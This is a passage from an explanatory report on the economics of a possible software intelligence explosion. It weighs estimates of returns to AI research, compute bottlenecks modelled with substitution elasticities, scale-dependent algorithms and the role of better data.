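With research effort tripling each year, the loop rises above 1 once efficiency grows more than about sevenfold a year, which is well within the range of Ho's guess. Faster growth in research effort lowers the loop's value, because it means the same progress took more work. Even if efficiency grows tenfold a year, the loop falls below 1 once research effort grows more than about 3.7-fold a year.

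Under the cost-share rule, the surge in coding agents probably did not push research effort past that rate, even though the share of research compute OpenAI gave them grew 100-fold in six months. The rule weights each input's growth by its share of the budget. If the agents' share rose 100-fold and ended at 4%, it was below 1% for most of the rise, and the whole surge added only about 4% to research effort. This estimate would be too low if the agents are worth much more than OpenAI spends on them.

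The ratio of growth rates equals the return to research only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. If algorithmic progress has recently been speeding up, the ratio understates the return.

### Why the fourfold gain is doubtful

Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold gain about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point, which would keep the loop near 0.6 even if efficiency grew tenfold a year. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code don't measure how much research they did.

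A larger problem is that research also needs chips, so a gain in staff productivity raises research effort by a smaller proportion. One study estimated that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the elasticity of research effort with respect to human work is also a third, making staff four times as productive raises research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point. At tenfold efficiency growth, the loop then has a strength of about 0.4. For the strength to reach 1, staff would have to be more than 30 times as productive as they were in February 2025.

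The conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining is therefore stronger than the table suggests. To reach the opposite conclusion, one would have to assume both that efficiency is growing fast and that the staff's own estimates represent a gain in the whole research effort.

That could change quite soon, because the gain per point may be rising, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest points were worth about 17% each. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to have grown over time, noting that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

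They also describe how to estimate the effect from spending instead of surveys. The method assumes that a better model is equivalent to a certain number of extra copies of the old one. Older estimates imply that one point on the index is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. By the cost-share rule, research effort rises by that percentage times internal inference's share of the research budget. If the share is 4%, one point adds only about 1% to research effort.

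On these figures, internal inference would have to be at least half of the research budget to reach the 15% threshold, or between a quarter and a half if efficiency grows tenfold a year. But a company could not pass the test just by moving chips to its AI researchers, because the cost-share rule holds only if the company minimises its costs. The method may also give too low an answer, since a better model can do some work that no number of copies of a weaker model could do.

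### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

The Jones equation adds up research effort into a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

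Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. The tasks are complements, and the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

Suppose AI becomes unlimited in efficiency, but only at half of research tasks. If the tasks are strict complements, Amdahl's law applies and the pace of research at most doubles. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, which lets plentiful work on some tasks partly make up for scarce work on others, the pace rises about sixfold. In both cases, it then stops rising until AI can do more of the tasks.

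Suppose AI learns to do nearly every task but becomes no more efficient. The same chips still run the same number of AI researchers, who are now spread over more tasks. If they supply as much labour as the human staff, total research can at most double. Greater capability raises the limit on how much research can be done, but reaching that limit takes more AI researchers, which the same chips can run only if AI becomes more efficient. In the long run, the pace of research depends on whichever of the two improves more slowly.

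A software-driven intelligence explosion requires two separate returns to research to both be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by dividing the logarithm of its growth (about 2.5-fold a year) by the logarithm of growth in laboratory staff (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These figures give a return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60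 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, only capability's did in 37%, only efficiency's did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations. Knowing efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

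That finding is fairly robust. The capability estimate relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour would lower the return to about 1.4, still above the figure for efficiency.

The estimate of the efficiency return is much less robust. Tadepalli counts only staff as research input. If experimental compute counts too, research input grows about 3.2-fold a year, and the return falls from 1.07 to 0.80. The numerator, efficiency growth, is also uncertain. In this model it measures how fast the cost of running AI falls, not the cost of training it, and the main evidence comes from the prices of a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025.

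Tadepalli's model includes only the compute used for internal inference. It leaves out final training runs and experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of compute for either would prevent an explosion. Managers in the model also cannot move chips between uses. People always do some of the tasks, and AI with better research judgement than any human counts only as more efficient AI.

Tadepalli's 49% is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' findings because they address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress is accelerating by itself now, while Tadepalli asks whether it eventually would if past trends continued. The two approaches also count different kinds of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues' main calibration covers only training, but an appendix adds a second loop through the cost of running models. They think this loop is weak at present, but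 it could bring the total above 1 even if the training loop alone fell short. When METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap gains early, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

### Returns once AI does all the research

Forethought's earlier paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, assumes that AI can do every research task and that research effort then rises in step with the quality of software. Under these assumptions, the second and third terms of Cunningham and colleagues' test multiply to 1, so only the return to research matters. With the 9% estimate, they multiply to about 0.56. A return of 1.5 would therefore be enough for an explosion after full automation but not under present conditions.

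Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, define the return as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. The central estimates they collect are 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 1.1 for linear programming. They then raise these estimates, perhaps doubling them once for improvements made after initial training and again for new capabilities that measures of efficiency miss. Their best guess for the return is between 1 and 4.

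All these estimates come from years when computing power was also growing quickly. With hardware fixed, researchers could run fewer new experiments and could not explore new model scales. Eth and Davidson lower their range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for this. The upward and downward adjustments are both judgements, and the final range includes values above and below the threshold.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried to improve the data. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and found central estimates above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. But the number of papers is a poor measure of effort. For example, language models borrow ideas from other fields, and a count of language papers leaves out the work behind those ideas. Including that work could raise or lower the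 estimate, depending on how fast it grew.

They also estimated the return from the growth of OpenAI's staff (2.3-fold a year) and compute (3.7-fold a year). If compute is weighted at two-thirds and staff at one-third, and efficiency grows threefold a year, the return is just under 1. That is close to Cunningham and colleagues' figure, which is somewhat reassuring, though the two estimates share much of their evidence.

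Ho and Whitfill also object to the Jones equation itself. Jones wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but an explosion would multiply research effort many times over within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough AI researchers it would allow any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, the researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

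A fixed supply of chips also weakens the loop after full automation. If research combines AI labour and experimental compute in the Cobb–Douglas form, with two-thirds of the weight on compute, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only about 26%. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of the return by three, which puts them all below 1. The same cut would turn Forethought's original range of 1 to 4 into roughly 0.3 to 1.3. The size of the cut depends on how well AI labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but their results were inconclusive.

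## Can more AI researchers make up for too few experiments?

Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut is a mild form of the compute objection. It assumes the Cobb–Douglas form, in which more AI labour always speeds up research, but with diminishing returns. Other sceptics of an intelligence explosion think that beyond some point more labour would add almost nothing. They argue that AI research needs experiments as well as thinking, because researchers can seldom work out in advance which changes to an algorithm will help. Experiments need chips, and a software-driven intelligence explosion adds none, so the number of experiments stays the same and the pace of research reaches a limit however much thinking the AI researchers do. Once research reaches that limit, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find.

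Almost everyone agrees that research needs experiments. They disagree about how far adding researchers can speed up progress without more experiments, and about whether a fixed stock of chips means a fixed number of experiments.

### How high is the ceiling?

Economists often describe the trade-off between two inputs with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula:

*Y* = [α · *K*^ρ + (1 − α) · *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

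Here *Y* is the pace of research, *K* is experimental compute and *L* is the labour of people and AI systems, each as a multiple of today's level. The weight α, between 0 and 1, equals the elasticity of *Y* with respect to *K* at today's levels. The exponent ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes, when it is 0 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, and the further it falls below 0, the closer the inputs come to strict complements.

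Economists also express this property as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs uses about σ% more chips per worker. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

When ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Unlimited labour therefore removes the second term, and with compute held at today's level the formula reduces to *Y* = α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, *Y* is 0.5^(−5), or 32. An unlimited number of AI researchers, however clever, would make research at most 32 times as fast as it is today.

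Tom Davidson calculates such ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was responding to researchers at Epoch AI, who had taken a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. That value gives a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of less than 6. The table adds results for research that has not yet reached the ceiling, and for the case where compute has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill assume.

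| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour, equal weights | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, two-thirds weight on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none | none |

When ρ is near zero, a small change in it greatly changes the ceiling but has much less effect on the speed that a thousandfold increase in labour would bring. Davidson concludes that if ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which he thinks most likely, compute would not hold back the early stages of an explosion. He treats the weight on compute as less important than ρ, but raising it from one half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to under 8.

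AI researchers are no more certain. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. With equal weights, the formula gives a speed of 2 when ρ is about −1 and 20 when ρ is about −0.07, so their guesses cover nearly the whole disputed range. The scenario let compute keep growing at its usual rate, which probably made the bottleneck look milder than it would be with a fixed supply of chips.

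A high ceiling would allow a large burst of progress before eventually ending the acceleration. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for an explosion once AI systems can fully replace human researchers. If labour and compute are substitutes, the return to research has to exceed 1. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the return multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1, which explains Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut. If labour and compute are complements, progress accelerates indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

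### What the laboratories' budgets show

Estimates from factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ inside AI companies. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. During that time compute became far cheaper relative to wages. A company that could easily replace people with chips would have used many more chips per employee. A company that needed the two in fixed proportions would have kept the ratio about the same and spent a smaller share of its budget on compute.

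Whitfill and Wu compared the logarithm of research compute per employee with the logarithm of wages relative to compute prices. The slope of the fitted line is σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. After allowing for lasting differences between the companies, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. On that estimate, a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

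But raw compute may be the wrong measure, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those take more compute every year. In an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, which they assumed was proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements.

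The results differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of an arithmetic operation halves while the largest model comes to need ten times as many operations. An experiment 1% of the size of that model then costs five times as much as before. If the company starts spending a larger share of its budget on chips, it might be buying more compute because compute is cheaper, which would suggest that compute and researchers are substitutes. It might instead be paying more for experiments it cannot do without, which would suggest that they are complements.

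The data are too weak to choose between them. No company publishes its research compute for all these years, so Whitfill and Wu set it to one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A wrong fraction would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate because it fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments. Once the regression controls for training compute, only the number of employees can vary on the left-hand side. An estimate of σ near zero then means only that headcount did not change much with relative prices, and is not evidence about how many large experiments the companies ran.

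The evidence for substitutes is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the side of complements. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The estimate for frontier-sized experiments stayed near or below zero in every check, but that consistency isn't very reassuring given how they constructed the data. Their argument against the simpler version is that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but σ changed completely.

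### Do fixed chips mean a fixed number of experiments?

One of Davidson's replies is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability, and can also run more AI researchers. When efficiency doubles both inputs in the formula, research effort doubles whatever the value of ρ. There is then no ceiling, and Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut no longer applies either, because they assume that better algorithms add nothing to the supply of experiments.

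The counterargument is that this counts the wrong experiments. Suppose researchers learn something useful only from models at least a tenth of the size of the company's next release. The invented laboratory has 10 units for its final training run and 45 for experiments, so each useful test takes at least 1 unit and the laboratory can run at most 45. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, the final run still uses 10 units but produces a better model, and a test a tenth of that size still uses 1 unit. The limit stays at 45 tests because the efficiency gain applies equally to the final run and the experiments.

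The laboratory could get around the shortage of experiments by holding its best model's capability constant and training each new version with less compute. Experiments would then shrink along with the final training run. For a while, the laboratory's AI researchers would need less and less compute but would not become more capable. It could later use the compute it saved to train a bigger model.

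Davidson answers that researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the company's compute. He also points out that over the past decade training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were a true bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

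The historical argument is good evidence against strict complements but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers was growing at the same time. Unless the inputs are strict complements, the additional researchers could have made up for some of the missing experiments. The world total may also be misleading, because the leading companies' share of all AI chips may have grown enough for each to keep running as many large experiments as before. Nobody has published a count of the large experiments each company runs.

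A similar argument works better against the simple formula, which uses raw compute as the input. Since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet showed what chips could do for AI, the compute available for experiments has grown perhaps 100-million-fold, and research labour perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the ratio of compute to labour rose 10,000-fold, ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs have equal elasticities today, then in 2012 the elasticity of compute was 40 times that of labour. Hiring more researchers would then have been almost pointless, which is hard to believe. But the number of frontier-sized experiments has changed far less than raw compute, so the argument is much weaker when that number is the input.

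Much therefore depends on how small an informative experiment can be. The researchers Forethought interviewed said that small experiments were already standard practice and were often limited by the time needed to write the code, so abundant AI labour would help most there. One warned that some methods work only on large models. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3.

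There is some published evidence that small experiments can produce useful innovations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind each from the original papers. About half needed no more operations than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing some of them took many chips at once.

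Among the innovations that did need substantial computation, the amount they needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. The computation used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. So the experiments that introduced new ideas have become smaller relative to frontier training runs, as Davidson would expect. But Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of confirming that an idea still helps at full size, and a company deciding what to put into its next model has to pay for both.

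A little compute is often enough to pick the better of two ideas, at least on small problems. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), an AI agent ran pilot experiments, such as training on a sample of the data, to predict which candidate solution would do better. It was right 79% of the time with five minutes per decision and 84% of the time with four hours, 48 times as long. A laboratory with many more ideas than chips could discard most of the bad ones using little compute, but choosing wrongly about one time in five would waste a lot of compute if the next step were a large training run.

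Davidson also objects that manufacturing studies measure the effect of having more workers, whereas an explosion would also bring smarter and faster ones. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to compare a company whose researchers were all as good as its top employee with the same company if they were all as good as its median one. Their median guess was that it would progress six times as fast in the first case. Most estimates of ρ also cover periods too short for firms to reorganise production around a newly plentiful input, and they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.

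These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures, but they do not establish the right value of ρ. Davidson believes ρ is above −0.2 largely because he judges the lower ceilings implausible, based on thinking through what abundant labour could do and talking to researchers. His overall estimate is therefore wide. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software could multiply effective training compute (physical compute times algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware.

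### What better experiments are worth

The formula has no separate term for how much researchers learn from each experiment, so learning more is in effect an increase in *K*. If researchers learn twice as much from every experiment, this has the same effect as doubling the laboratory's chips, and the ceiling on research doubles. Adding AI researchers of the same quality brings research closer to that ceiling but doesn't raise it.

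*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this effect directly. It gave AI models eight research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, with 40 hours on a single H100 chip for each attempt. The models only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in programming skill could not affect the comparison. At least two of 24 recruited human experts also attempted each problem on the same terms, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

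A model's score is its compute multiplier, the ratio of the chip time the best expert needed for a given result to the chip time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it typically matched the best expert with less than half the chip time. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. If that skill carried over to a whole laboratory that had previously relied on unaided experts, a ceiling of 32 would rise to about 74.

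The models' final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. An explosion would require models to get far beyond the expert's result, not just reach it in half the time. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model label the originality of 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so the lack of originality may be due as much to the 40-hour problems as to the limits of AI.

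They came close to testing whether thinking can replace experiments when they ran Claude Opus 5.0 with increasing amounts of reasoning. Its multiplier rose each time. In the most extreme version, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or the current experiment had finished. It used this time to predict results and set conditions for stopping experiments early. Its compute went 1.38 times as far as under the ordinary maximum setting, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have added nothing. The total cost of a run rose by 53%.

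More compute can also fail to help when experiments are poorly designed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that running OpenAI's coding agent Codex on much faster chips did not consistently improve the papers it wrote. Their average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent was limited by its ability to design experiments. This is consistent with the compute objection, because when two inputs are complements, the scarcer one limits how much the other helps. Chips will probably become the scarcer input as AI systems get better at designing experiments.

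TasteVal's problems are also easier to learn from than frontier research. A scoring program usually returned a reliable score within ten minutes, and every experiment fitted on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. The benchmark measures experiments run one after another, whereas a company runs thousands at once. It also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth working on.

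Even so, the trend could matter for the test of self-sustaining acceleration. At the recent rate, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes a unit of experimental compute about 15% more effective, almost exactly the gain in research effort that Cunningham and colleagues' threshold requires. But the gain counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that in a fully automated laboratory, the loop would sustain itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the benefit of more capable AI researchers. If people still account for a third of research spending, better experiments supply at most two-thirds of the required gain. In that case, the loop cannot sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30% of spending, which they probably do at today's companies.

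In this calculation, the self-improvement loop is stronger if AI labour and experiments are complements. Jaffe and Sherburn use fixed spending shares, but with complements, the elasticity of research with respect to experiments rises towards 1 as AI labour becomes abundant and experiments scarce. Making each experiment more informative would then raise research output almost proportionally. A shortage of chips therefore makes additional AI researchers less useful, but makes better judgement about what to test more useful.

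### How to measure the bottleneck

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but it is unclear whether experiments do need this. Ho and Whitfill think that more statistics on past budgets will not settle the question. They propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They would also test how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones, and run controlled experiments to measure how much past progress came from better data.

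Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising labour as well as compute. Randomly assigning human researchers would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour as a stand-in. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers' answers would probably not be enough to estimate ρ. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by 41% in the Cobb–Douglas case (ρ = 0) and by 38% if ρ is −0.4. No manager could reliably tell these apart, even though adding researchers can speed up research without limit in the first case but by less than a factor of six in the second. With a hundred times the labour, the formula gives research 10 times as fast in the first case and 3.9 times as fast in the second, a difference that an experiment could detect. Only AI systems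 could supply that much extra labour at a reasonable cost.

Some of the tools for such a test already exist. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a research environment in which an AI agent spends a fixed budget on data, training and evaluation. Experimenters can see how the agent's results change when they vary only the budget. To learn whether a fixed number of chips puts a ceiling on progress, they would have to vary AI labour separately from the compute for experiments. They would also have to repeat the test with larger and larger models, and Ho and Whitfill point out that very few organisations have enough chips to do that at the frontier.

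## Do better algorithms still need bigger training runs?

A company with enough chips for its experiments could still have too few for training. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If most progress comes from algorithms like these, it will slow once training runs stop growing, even if researchers keep having good ideas.

The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out where past progress came from. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study led by Anson Ho that produced the threefold yearly figure, had inferred from published results that training became roughly 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each one saved.

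### Which innovations depend on scale

Most of the innovations they tested were changes to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They included new ways to track word order, keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range, and adjust the model as it learns. Most of these changes made training less than twice as efficient. The team also tested the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. In small models, all the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Including published estimates for better data and other innovations that the team did not test brings the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

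The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. In both designs, the error above an unavoidable minimum fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. The later changes to the Transformer, by contrast, saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every size.

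The benefit of a second innovation, a better balance between model size and training data, also depends on scale. In 2020 a widely cited paper recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022 the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model showed that model size and training data should grow together. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs, but the waste grew with the size of the run.

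Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, credit the Transformer with a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction with 3.7-fold and everything else they count with 2.6-fold. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total.

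Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as efficiency growth of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. These rates match the 76-fold and 22,000-fold totals spread over 11 years. The frontier rate therefore includes gains that Gundlach's team could not explain. The team's own total of 3,360-fold works out at 2.1-fold a year.

The frontier figures are extrapolated from experiments that, as Ho points out, used about 100,000 times less compute than the training runs they are supposed to explain. The 2023 total falls to 485 if the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller and rises to 35,860 if it is 25% larger. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed that gap. Ho's 2024 study attributed only about 20% of algorithmic gains to the Transformer, compared with 72% in Gundlach's reconstruction.

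The experiments could also have understated the role of scale. James Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) gives the example of mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word. Gundlach's team counted it as a constant twofold gain, but two other studies estimated gains of 7-fold and 20-fold in larger runs. Both found that the gain grew with compute.

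### What would happen if training runs stopped growing

If research effort triples each year, the return to research is 0.83 when efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, but only 0.37 when it grows 1.5-fold. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) accepts that holding training compute constant might halve the return, and that this "could very plausibly block" a software-driven explosion. But Eth and Davidson had already halved their range for the return, partly for this reason, so halving it again would count some of the same problem twice.

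The 1.5-fold rate is also too low for a company whose training runs are already large. Suppose a company had owned enough chips in 2012 for a training run of 2023 size and never bought more. On Gundlach's figures, the discoveries of the next 11 years would still have made its training 3,360 times as efficient, because the Transformer would have brought a 352-fold gain as soon as someone invented it.

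Such a company misses out on the growth in value of algorithms it already has. The Transformer's gain was about 77-fold in the training runs of 2017 and 352-fold in those of 2023. That increase makes up a little under a fifth of the 3,360-fold total, again in logarithms. The greater danger is that the next algorithm as important as the Transformer will bring little gain in any training run the company has the computing power to do.

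Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this danger. The usual assumption is that capability equals *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. They replace it with

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then help only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*², however good the algorithms become. The table uses the invented laboratory, which has 10 units for its final training run. The scale for *A* is arbitrary.

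| Algorithms, *A* | Training compute, *T* | Usual assumption, *A* × *T* | Extreme case, min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |

Raising algorithmic efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Above 10, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, the third term in the test for self-sustaining acceleration, is zero. The strength of the loop is therefore zero, even with unlimited AI researchers. More training compute becomes extremely valuable, since doubling it quadruples capability. The laboratory could double it by moving 10 units from experiments to training, but it has 100 units in all, so it could do this only a few times.

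### Would researchers find different algorithms?

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply to their own example. Perhaps researchers found algorithms that work best in large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and so had little reason to look for algorithms that get more out of a fixed amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, they might find those algorithms too. Economists call this effect of incentives on the direction of research directed technical change.

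GPT-2 offers a partial test, because people have been trying to match its performance in less training time since 2019. Training time had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which is as fast as the frontier rate. None of that fall came from the switch to Transformers, because GPT-2 was already one. Under the min(*A*, *T*) model, matching GPT-2 always requires some minimum amount of compute. If none of the fall came from faster chips, the original run must have used at least 700 times that minimum.

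Methods designed mainly for larger models have helped small ones much less. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using published methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer methods and datasets together raised efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year. The GPT-2 figure is higher, as one would expect if researchers find the kind of algorithm they look for. But the two rates are not strictly comparable, because Patel and Han scored their models on multiple-choice questions, while the GPT-2 figure uses the model's error in predicting text.

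Gundlach's experiments cannot settle this question, because they tested innovations that had become standard. A method that helped only in small runs would probably never have become standard in large models, so the experiments are weak evidence of how many such methods exist.

Ho doubts that researchers could easily find algorithms that greatly improve a model without more training compute. If such algorithms were easy to find, researchers would probably have found them already. One reply is that researchers had little incentive to look, but this is weaker for university researchers, who have worked with small budgets for years. The GPT-2 record also concerns a level of performance that people already knew how to reach, whereas an explosion requires models better than any that exist, trained in runs no larger than today's.

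Growing runs may also have made good algorithms easier to recognise. Tillman argues that even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale, whereas in a small run careless work could hide the difference. A company with fixed compute wouldn't have this advantage. But if its runs were already enormous when they stopped growing, it might have plenty left to discover, because researchers would have had little time to explore algorithms that work at that size. Tillman therefore thinks scale-dependence could make an explosion either less or more likely.

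The reply makes a hard ceiling on progress unlikely, at least near the scale of GPT-2. It gives much less reason to expect progress to continue at the old rate if compute stays fixed. To keep up that rate, researchers would need new discoveries to replace the gains that used to come from growing training runs, and nobody has measured how hard that is at the frontier.

### Is most of this progress really better data?

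Better data could provide some of those gains without a larger training run. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, which includes a lot of synthetic mathematics and code aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. He admits that his case rests on experience and is "theoretically just vibes". To test it, he proposes training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

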